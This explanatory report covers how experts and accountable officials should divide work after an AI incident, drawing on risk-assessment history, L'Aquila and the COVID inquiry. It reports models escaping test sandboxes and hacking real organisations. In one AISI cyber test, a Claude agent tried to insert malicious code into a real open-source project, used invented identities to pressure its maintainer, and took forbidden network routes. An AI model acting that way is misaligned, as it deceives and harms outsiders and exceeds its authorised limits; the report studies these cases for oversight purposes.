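# After an AI incident: what experts should diagnose and what accountable officials must decide

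## AI incidents and the people who respond to them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside what its operator authorised. Suppose a company is testing a new model before release, and the model produces a working attack on software that real organisations run. The company needs to know who may switch the model off and whom it must tell. Engineers can find out whether the attack works, whether the model would produce it again and what damage it could do. Their findings do not settle whether the law allows a government to cut off the model's users, or whether the danger justifies the disruption. Somebody with legal authority has to decide both questions, usually in a hurry and on incomplete evidence.

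The example resembles real events. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had disclosed over the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test them, and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought it possible that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes had occurred.

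### What counts as an incident

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), all US agencies, published a definition that fits that summer's events. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary recommendations on AI agents. These are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, such as running programs or sending messages. The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, whether to mark out the task or to keep humans in oversight of it. The breach can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss,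 which stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Their full phrase is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. The wording follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The label can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and an agent does not have to be superhuman to cause a control incident.

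The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an outsider hides commands in material that an agent reads (a prompt injection), or plants a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. They would presumably say the same of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. This makes the opening example ambiguous. It was a control incident if the testers set the model some other task and it broke into real software along the way, but not if they asked for an attack and the model wrote one inside the sandbox, however alarming the result.

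A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines mainly as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority. The source of a control incident is an AI system, whether or not the target is a computer system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident without hacking anything.

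When it announced the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That wording seems to exclude an escape that affected nobody, which the formal definition clearly covers. The formal definition is better to work with, because even a harmless escape shows that the controls failed.

Other definitions of an incident differ. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposed two categories. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model or poisoning of its training data. The second is harm from the use or malfunction of an AI system, from criminal misuse to an agent that games its objective. An agent that oversteps its limits but does no damage does not fit clearly into either category. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered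 through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader definition. A developer would write a "national security case" for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before public deployment. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If the company in the opening example had claimed that its model could not write working attacks, the test result alone would count as an incident, even if the model had disobeyed no instructions and harmed no one. The choice of definition therefore determines whether officials hear about dangerous capabilities or only about agents that escape their limits.

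### The four parties

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post of 5 August (Xiyue, 2026), lists four parties that need to cooperate in a response: the laboratory that holds the initial evidence, an independent technical evaluator, the government officials with authority to act, and the institutions responsible for public oversight and review.

The developer has the logs, which record what went into the model, what came out and what the agent did. It also has a lot to lose from what they show. Xiyue lists financial, competitive, reputational and political pressures to produce a coherent story quickly, and suspects that the institution closest to the evidence may be the least prepared to judge its significance independently. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that developers relied almost entirely on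 other AI systems to monitor models under test because there was so much data. A developer's first account of an incident may therefore rest on what one AI system flagged about another.

Independent evaluators are technical bodies outside the developer that examine the evidence, and some are private. Johnson cites critics who complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies do not bring in established incident-response firms.

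Britain has a public evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers about the risks. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In June 2026 its website placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a newer government page places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, rate its work highly but point out that it cannot compel companies to share their models and so relies on their goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, made the same criticism in July and added that AISI's testing is disconnected from regulatory action (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). It called for a regulator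 that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies harm.

The American counterpart is CAISSI, a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and conducting unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The page does not list any power to order companies to act.

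CAISSI is almost certainly the renamed CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISSI has the same mission that NIST (2025) gave CAISI, to be industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research, except that "SI" replaces "AI" in the wording. CAISSI's page also still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under CAISI's name. Given the September order on terminology, a renaming explains all this far better than the creation of a second body.

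It is less clear how independent CAISSI will remain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The move might well speed up a response, but it would also have people who assess evidence report directly to officials with a political stake in what follows from it.

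CISA and the NSA have broader jobs. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, works on the security of civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* cite the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which requires civilian federal agencies to notify and consult CISA about information security incidents. This requirement does not apply to AI companies. The NSA leads the government's work in cryptology, which covers foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and it now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

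Of these four bodies, AISI and CAISSI cannot give a developer orders. The two security agencies can give orders, but to other parts of government. Under the 2014 statute, Homeland Security can issue binding directives to civilian agencies about their own systems, and a 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA's director a similar role for national security systems. Neither power, on its face, lets the agency switch off a model in a private laboratory.

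Where the law provides for that decision, it belongs to accountable officials, people with legal authority to act for the public whom others can question, overrule or remove. The bluntest measure they can take is a halt order, a government instruction to suspend some or all access to a model, such as the one the US government applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Britain appears to have no equivalent. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's arrangements, along with statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting.

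The same committee is an example of a reviewing body. Its eleven members come from three parties, and the Commons appoints them to examine a department's spending, administration and policy. After an incident, they can examine how the department handled it and publish their findings, but they cannot halt a model. In the United States, Congress has taken on a similar role in its hearings on the summer's escapes.

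### A proposal for the first 72 hours

Xiyue's post assigns work to these parties over the first three days. It has no official standing. Xiyue calls it an "early-stage proposal", asks people who work in AI governance whether such a division of responsibility is workable, and cautions that its four periods mark shifts in emphasis and overlap in practice. The proposal is useful because it sets a definite point where diagnosis ends and decision begins.

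In the first six hours, the response team's priority is to preserve evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. The team secures the logs, records which versions of the model and the evaluation were in use, restricts access to the material and documents the full sequence of prompts and outputs. It describes the behaviour separately from any interpretation. Where possible, it also pauses access to the affected part of the system while it checks reproducibility, meaning how often rerunning the situation produces the same behaviour. Under this plan, an employee of the developer is the first person to switch anything off, and can do so before any government has heard of the incident.

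Between hours 6 and 24, investigators check whether the model produced a new, working exploit (a way to attack a flaw in software), whether it really evaded monitoring, and whether any outside user received information they could act on. Xiyue wants them to take ordinary explanations seriously. The model may have reproduced an attack from its training data, combined things it had already learned, or written something that would fail outside the test environment. Faulty logging may explain the apparent evasion. The laboratory should reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but should not certify its own account as final.

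An outside evaluator therefore needs secure access to the evidence and enough expertise to dispute the laboratory's interpretation of it. Before the analysis is complete, the evaluator also needs authority to recommend safeguards or refer the matter to someone who can require them. The laboratory's preliminary report should rank the competing explanations, give a level of confidence for each conclusion, identify missing evidence and record any disagreement among investigators. For instance, investigators might conclude that the behaviour is consistent with evasion of monitoring but that nobody has yet established intent or robustness. In Britain, the outside evaluation would depend on the developer's consent, since AISI has no right to the evidence.

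From hour 24 to hour 48 more experts join, and they complete what can be called the technical diagnosis: what happened and why, how reliably it recurs, what it could cause if it spread and whether anyone could check the spread. Officials then decide what to do. Xiyue reserves five matters for them:

- whether to halt access to the model;
- whether to warn similar laboratories;
- whether to give technical details of the exploit to the affected maintainers, the people responsible for the vulnerable software;
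- whether to assess how widely the exploit has already spread outside the laboratory;
- whether to contact foreign counterparts with a warning.

According to Xiyue, the right choice depends on legal authorities, economic costs, national security, civil liberties, risks to the public and other considerations that technical expertise alone cannot settle. Experts inform the decision, and the record should state who made it, on what basis and when. How far an exploit has spread, however, is a question of fact for investigators. Officials can give them the authority to look, since the search may reach into other companies' systems.

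The last period, from hour 48 to hour 72, concerns what to tell everyone else. By then staff may be talking, and users may have noticed unexplained restrictions. Full disclosure could help someone repeat the attack, while silence leaves room for rumour, so Xiyue divides the information according to each group's role. The public learns whether access has been paused, why there is an investigation, who is conducting it and when to expect the next update. Evaluators and officials see much more. Details that would allow replication go only to people who need them to assess or fix the problem. This resembles coordinated disclosure, in which those who can repair a flaw hear of it before the public, on an agreed timetable. Any secrecy must be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later. If the incident seems to have a foreign connection, officials should use a prearranged technical channel before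 they blame anyone in public.

The timetable suits an anomaly that is still inside the laboratory better than it suits the escapes of summer 2026, in which agents had already hacked outside organisations. A warning that waits for an official decision on the second day would reach such organisations late. The 24-hour limit in the 2025 proposal would bring the government in sooner, but with a less certain diagnosis. Xiyue's plan allows an evaluator to refer a case upward early but gives no threshold for doing so.

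Xiyue argues that the four parties lack a "trusted interface", not expertise. This interface, to be built before any incident, would consist of agreed thresholds for reporting, secure channels, common standards for preserving evidence, and a clear, separate assignment of the authority to diagnose and the authority to decide. Officials should settle beforehand which risks they will accept and which emergency powers they would use, but should not take over the diagnosis once an incident begins. Much of this remains unbuilt in the United States. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November that followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

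## Why diagnosis and decision are divided, and how far they can be

On the second day of Xiyue's timetable, investigators hand the case to officials. The usual argument for such a handover is that evidence can establish how likely a harm is and how an action would affect it, but not which losses people ought to bear. Suppose investigators prove that a model can write attacks on hospital software, and that suspending it would deprive thousands of small firms of a tool they depend on. No further test of the model would show whether the firms should bear that loss to protect the hospitals' patients. In a democracy, the people affected have a claim to make that choice through accountable officials. At the World Health Organization, similarly, an emergency committee of experts advises and the director-general decides.

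The division also protects the evidence. An official who has already promised to keep a model running has a reason to want a mild diagnosis. If the diagnosis is a separate document with its own authors, anyone who slants it to fit the decision runs some risk of being caught.

### The Red Book and its revision

The best-known statement of this division comes from chemical regulation. By the early 1980s, US agencies were in bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some critics feared that policy preferences would distort the science. Congress ordered a study, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), widely known as the Red Book. In the report, risk assessment means using the "factual base" to define the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. Risk management means weighing policy alternatives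 and choosing a regulatory action, which brings in social, economic and political concerns.

The committee divided assessment into four steps, each with a rough counterpart in an AI investigation. Hazard identification establishes whether a chemical causes the effect at all, much as investigators establish whether the model produced the attack. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the exposure to the probability of harm. For a model, the nearest equivalent is how the danger grows with a user's or agent's access and effort. Exposure assessment estimates how many people the chemical reaches, or how many systems run the vulnerable software. Risk characterisation then describes the overall risk and its uncertainty.

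The Red Book committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, though people often remember the report for separating the two. It rejected a proposal to move assessment into a separate organisation, arguing that this would not improve the data and would make assessors slower to respond to what regulators needed to know. The two functions interact in practice, and the committee wanted communication in both directions. It preferred procedural safeguards, chiefly written assessments that state the basis for each inference and independent scientific review of major assessments. D. Warner North, a committee member, later recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that most of the recommendations concerned how to summarise the science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces its present practice to the report.

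The committee's argument against a separate organisation applies only partly to AI. The agencies it studied did not make the chemicals they assessed, so its reasons for keeping assessors close to officials do not weaken the case for an evaluator outside the developer. By the committee's reasoning, the reported move of CAISSI's leaders to the White House would be more troubling if written assessments, open to outside review, also stopped appearing.

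The committee also recognized that risk assessment requires judgment as well as fact-finding. An assessor who uses data on rats at high doses to estimate risks to humans at low doses must choose a mathematical model, and the data may not show which one is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices in risk management. It wanted agencies to make as many of these assessment choices as possible in advance, through uniform "inference guidelines" that left room for unusual evidence.

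The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, written by a later committee of the council, revised the scheme in 1996. It still found the distinction useful for insulating science from political pressure and for keeping the size of a risk apart from the cost of coping with it. It objected to a strict sequence in which scientists finish their work, summarise it and pass it on, because the summary may not cover what officials need to know. The EPA, for example, had spent $6 million reassessing the health risks of dioxin, particularly cancer, but officials deciding where to put a waste incinerator had to consider many other chemicals and many outcomes besides cancer. Better data on emissions could not have met the objection of people living near a planned incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. They feared that by the time the definitive risk analysis was done, so much money would have gone into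 building and testing the plant that the government could no longer refuse it, whatever the analysis found.

The 1996 committee therefore wanted officials and affected people to help frame the questions at the start, and to revisit those questions as results came in. It did not want scientists to make the final choice. "No amount of analysis", it wrote, can determine whether a 30 percent lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15 percent risk to two.

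For an AI incident, this suggests that officials should tell investigators early what information they will need to make a decision. An official considering whether to suspend a model needs to know whether its users would move to a rival model that can write the same attack, and investigators focused on the first model's logs may never check. The committee thought extensive public participation was only occasionally worthwhile, and there is hardly time for any in a three-day response. Officials would have to consult hospitals, software maintainers and users before an incident.

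### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of judgement. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. An official who does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. An official who acts pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the action fails to avert, p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

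p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

In an invented case, investigators suspect that a model can produce a working attack on a hospital-records system, and an official is considering suspending it for two weeks. The suspension would cost users and the developer $200 million. If the danger is real, the attack would cause $5 billion in losses. The suspension would avert only 60 percent of those losses, because copies of the attack may already be in circulation. The official should then suspend the model if the probability that the danger is real is above 200 / (0.6 × 5,000), or about 7 percent. If the potential loss is $1 billion instead, the threshold rises to about 33 percent.

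Suppose the investigators put p at 10 percent. With the higher loss, doing nothing costs $500 million on average and suspending costs $400 million, so the official should suspend. With the lower loss, the figures are $100 million and $240 million, so the official should not suspend. People who disagree about how much weight to give deaths and delayed operations might assign these two values of L to the same outage. The investigators could be entirely right about the model and still be unable to settle that disagreement.

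| Term | What experts can estimate | What needs public judgement |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the danger is real | Whether the attack works and whether the model would produce it again | Which dangers are serious enough to investigate first |
| e, share of the loss averted | How far a suspension would reduce attacks, given copies and rival models | Which actions are lawful and acceptable |
| L, loss if the danger is real | How many systems would fail, for how long, and with what injuries | How to weigh deaths, lost privacy and disruption against money |
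| C, cost of acting | Lost revenue and interrupted services | Who should bear the cost, and whether anyone should compensate them |

The formula compares one action with doing nothing, but officials usually have more choices. Suppose they could suspend only the model's use as an autonomous agent, at a cost of $20 million, and avert 40 percent of the $5 billion loss. If p is 10 percent, the full suspension has a net gain of $100 million and the partial one has a net gain of $180 million. The full suspension passes the formula's test, but the partial one is better as long as p is below 18 percent. Delay can also raise the threshold. If waiting two days for a firmer diagnosis lets the attack spread, so that a full suspension averts only 30 percent of the loss, its threshold doubles to about 13 percent.

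This formula accounts poorly for rights. If a suspension cuts people off because of their nationality, or prevents them from publishing, adding a few million dollars to C does not capture the objection. A right normally limits what a government may do to some people for the benefit of others, however large L is. The formula also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, so $200 million counts the same whether it falls on one rich developer or on thousands of small firms.

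An official can lift a suspension next week, but nobody can recall a published attack or revive the dead. This difference favours a short, early suspension over waiting for certainty, but a single figure for L does not capture it. Very large losses also make the threshold for suspension extremely low. If L were $5 trillion, the $200 million suspension would pass the test at a p of about one in 15,000. Investigators working for a day or two cannot reliably tell that probability from one ten times smaller, so an official who followed the formula literally would suspend models on almost any suspicion. For such cases it is probably better to agree beforehand on precautions that do not depend on so precise an estimate.

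### Whether experts can report without deciding

The calculation assumes that experts can hand over p without weighing L and C themselves. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

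The threshold formula is based on much the same idea. In the $5 billion case, wrongly leaving the model running costs a net $2.8 billion, because suspending it would have saved $3 billion for $200 million. Wrongly suspending it costs $200 million. The first mistake is 14 times as costly as the second, so a probability of one in 15 is enough to justify suspension.

AI evaluators face Rudner's problem when they decide whether to say they "reproduced" an incident. Suppose, in another invented example, that evaluators rerun an incident 20 times under the same conditions and the behaviour returns in three runs. Reporting that they reproduced it may lead to a suspension, while reporting that they could not reliably reproduce it may lead officials to drop the matter. Either wording seems defensible on the count alone, so an evaluator who picks one has probably considered which mistake would be worse.

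Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. One hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others. The evidence that a vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for use on animals but not on children, and the scientist cannot set one standard for both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that assigning a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of confidence required accepting this further hypothesis.

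Jeffrey's advice is clearly right for the evaluator's headline. Reporting that the behaviour returned in three of 20 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38 percent, is more useful than reporting that it was "reproduced". That result might justify warning another laboratory, which has little downside, without justifying cutting off every customer's access. However, the recurrence rate is not the same as p. A behaviour that returns in 15 percent of runs is almost certain to recur among thousands of users, but investigators still have to establish whether it would do any damage.

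In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied Rudner's point to an earlier stage of research. She discussed studies of dioxin in which pathologists examined slides from the same rats' livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Scientists have to classify borderline slides before they can calculate a probability from the results, and a scientist more worried about false alarms may classify them differently from one more worried about missed dangers. AI evaluators will have borderline runs too. If the agent began the attack but abandoned it in four further runs of the 20, the count is three or seven, depending on whether the evaluators include those four.

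The design of the test matters as much. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has about an 82 percent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 runs. An evaluator who then reports no evidence of a problem has followed normal scientific practice, but here that practice would favour keeping the model available. As the 1996 committee observed, the usual null hypothesis puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would restrict an activity.

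Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their findings with ranges and conditions until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. The evaluators could report that there were between three and seven returns, depending on whether abandoned attempts count, and they would not have to weigh errors to say so. Hedging handles the borderline runs well enough, but it helps less with choosing which tests to run, because evaluators cannot hedge about a condition that nobody tried. Officials also need a yes or no at some points, since a duty to report or a power to suspend must have a trigger.

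The Red Book's inference guidelines offer a reasonable model for handling value judgements in diagnosis. Before any incident, officials and evaluators could agree on how many runs to make, whether an abandoned attempt counts, and which results trigger which steps. Officials should approve these rules because they determine who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain. Evaluators can then apply the rules without considering who would gain from the result, while still publishing the raw counts and explaining any departure from the rules. Some value judgements would remain in the diagnosis, but outsiders could find them.

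### L'Aquila

Rules of this kind do not help if an official misstates the experts' finding. In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. After a larger tremor of magnitude 4.1 on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its expert Major Risks Committee for the next day, as Physics World reported. According to an editorial in Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists at the meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake but did not call it certain. The public message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was reassuring. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* recounts the claim that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

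Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. In October 2012, after a 13-month trial, the court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, faulted the defendants for a "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat. He rejected the view, held by many scientists, that the verdict punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. On appeal, the defence argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and the deaths, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

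The appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to a news report reposted by the blog Volcano Madness (2015), the appeal judges called Billi's approach "uncertain and fallacious" and held that the experts could not be faulted for saying that the tremors gave no reason to think a major earthquake more likely. Many other seismologists think that such tremors can raise the risk. On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, confirmed the six acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the geophysics institute that had employed two of the scientists. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

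The outcome, in which criminal liability rested on the official who reassured the public, supports the division less clearly than it seems to, because expert and official roles overlapped. De Bernardinis was himself a member of the panel, and another defendant, Mauro Dolce, headed the department's seismic-risk office. The prosecutor also made a serious point when he complained that the scientists had not objected to the energy-discharge theory. Experts who do not make the decision can still correct an official who misreports them, and an arrangement for AI incidents should give evaluators an explicit right to do so.

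The reassurance also took a decision away from the residents. For a household, a night outdoors is a small inconvenience and might avert nearly all of the harm to the people in it, so even a small p could justify it. "No danger" implied that families had no decision to make, whereas "We do not know that the risk has risen" would have left them free to make it.

### "Following the science"

British ministers drew on their experts' authority in another way during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE does not make policy and advises only on scientific matters, as Hallett (2025) explains in *Core decision-making and political governance*, her report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Yet ministers said they were "following the science" so often that the BBC called it a mantra. One written submission, published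 by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), argued that balancing competing considerations was "the job of elected politicians" and that the slogan obscured this.

In a passage reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry agreed that the phrase misled the public into thinking that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice. It found that this impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered. It also found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four UK nations received substantive economic modelling. In the formula's terms, ministers had a great deal of advice about p and L but very little about C. They also did not always follow the science. The BBC reported the inquiry's finding that ministers devised Eat Out to Help Out, an August 2020 scheme to support restaurants and other hospitality venues, "in the absence of any scientific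 advice".

The slogan also hid uncertainty. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infection. A minister who treats the advisers' best estimate as an instruction has little reason to ask what happens if it is wrong.

Hallett judged that SAGE gave high-quality advice throughout the pandemic and needed no fundamental change, although she found weaknesses in how it recruited members, took commissions and communicated its advice. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. The more serious faults were in the links between advisers and ministers. From March to May 2020 Vallance could not tell clearly how scientific advice was reaching the ministerial groups that ran the response. He said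 officials could "ask better questions" once a simpler structure replaced those groups. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, set up a separate Scottish group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly.

Intermediaries also caused trouble in Wales. Public Health Wales normally reached ministers only through the chief medical officer, and Mark Drakeford, then first minister, could not rule out that more direct contact early in 2020 would have changed what his government did. Northern Ireland came closest to merging diagnosis and decision. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, gave medical advice and also had policy responsibilities in the Department of Health. Hallett doubted that he could advise the whole executive without reflecting his department's interests, and recommended making the post independent. Northern Ireland had no group of its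 own to interpret SAGE's papers until 27 April 2020, after the one adviser who set it up had returned from sick leave.

Officials also drew the line between science and policy in the wrong place at least once. When SAGE formed its behavioural science group in February 2020, the government left communications out of the group's remit, treating them as an operational matter. Hallett accepted that issuing messages was the government's job, but thought the behavioural research behind them should have stayed with the scientists. An AI incident could easily produce the same mistake. Officials should decide whether to warn users, but experts have evidence on how users will react to a warning and whether its wording will help someone repeat the attack.

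The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* proposes openness as the main remedy for the misleading slogan. It says that in a national emergency, governments should routinely publish their technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters, along with the minutes of expert groups, unless there is good reason not to. In its response, the UK government listed failures that included not turning scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way. Governments will have good reason to withhold advice more often in AI incidents than in epidemics, because a full technical account may help an attacker. Officials could still publish the drawbacks they considered and the reasons for their choice.

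### Deference to technologists

A critic who accepts all this might still object that experts already decide too much in AI policy. Mittelsteadt (2023) made this case in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, when the US Senate was turning to computer scientists for advice on regulation. He counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist himself, did not deny that the government needed more technical staff, but he objected that it put them in charge of questions outside their field.

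Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress created to study a public computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although whether high costs kept researchers out was an economic question. Their 104-page report described in detail how to run the resource but contained only two paragraphs on whether the problem existed. Mittelsteadt believed it mostly did not. This is one example, it concerns a spending programme rather than an emergency, and his critique dates from 2023. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that officials no longer always wait for technologists to lead.

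The objection still applies to incident response, because "expert" tends to mean someone who understands the model. Such a person can estimate p and part of e, but has no special knowledge of what a two-week suspension would do to a hospital or a payroll company. Economists and the people who run those services would have to supply most of C and much of L, and a response team that consults them only after the technical diagnosis will repeat the imbalance that the COVID-19 inquiry found. Officials also need their own technical staff. If nobody on an official's staff can question an estimate of 10 percent, the evaluator's recommendation will usually become the decision, even if the law assigns that decision to the official.

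## How experts establish what happened, whether it recurs and what it could cause

An official's staff need to know how investigators arrived at an estimate of 10 percent before they can question it. Investigators list the possible causes, rerun the situation with changes to see which causes fit, and estimate what the behaviour could cause outside the case they studied. Few AI incidents have been investigated this fully in public. One of the best documented took place at AISI, the British evaluator, during its own testing in July 2026.

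### The AISI test of July 2026

AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack by giving AI agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent has to find protected data in a simulated network. To see the models' full ability, AISI left internet access open and switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later.

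They found that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. The agent had also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Before publishing, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the users the agent had approached.

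AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that Mythos 5's actions came from 9 of its 43 runs. No agent escaped its sandbox, because the internet access was deliberate. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had expressly told them to leave outsiders alone either. The US agencies' definition of a control incident still covers the case because it includes implicit limits.

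### From the record to rival explanations

Investigators need the logs and version numbers secured in the first hours under Xiyue's plan. They also need a record of the safeguards in force and of every response the agent received. The version number matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name, and a replay on the newer version would test a different model.

For long tasks, investigators also need the agent's intermediate summaries. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). In the AISI case, the summary described real people as "personas", although nobody had established that they were fictional, and the agent kept working from that description. An investigator who saved only the agent's commands would have missed this possible cause.

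At this stage experts also search for similar events, which is easy to do badly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. In September it reported that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first screening flagged, and found nothing else as severe. AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These counts are lower limits, because a screening model can miss whatever its instructions do not describe.

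Xiyue advises separating behaviour from interpretation, which takes some care. Investigators can observe that an agent submitted malicious code, but they can only infer that it believed the maintainer was fictional. Anthropic made a similar inference in July, when it said its models had attacked real targets because the models took the targets for part of a simulation. It based the claim on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. In September Anthropic withdrew the claim and conceded that it should not have inferred so much about belief from what the models wrote.

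For the AISI incident, the published evidence suggests at least five explanations, and several could be true together:

- Mythos 5 made a reasonable mistake about whether the maintainer was real. In that case, clear evidence should stop it.
- It read the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. In that case, new facts should change its conduct very little.
- Faulty instructions pushed it out of bounds. Some prompts put off-limits a network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 runs with such prompts Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI also saw unauthorised conduct in runs with correct instructions.
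- Nobody had explicitly forbidden the conduct, so a prohibition should reduce it.
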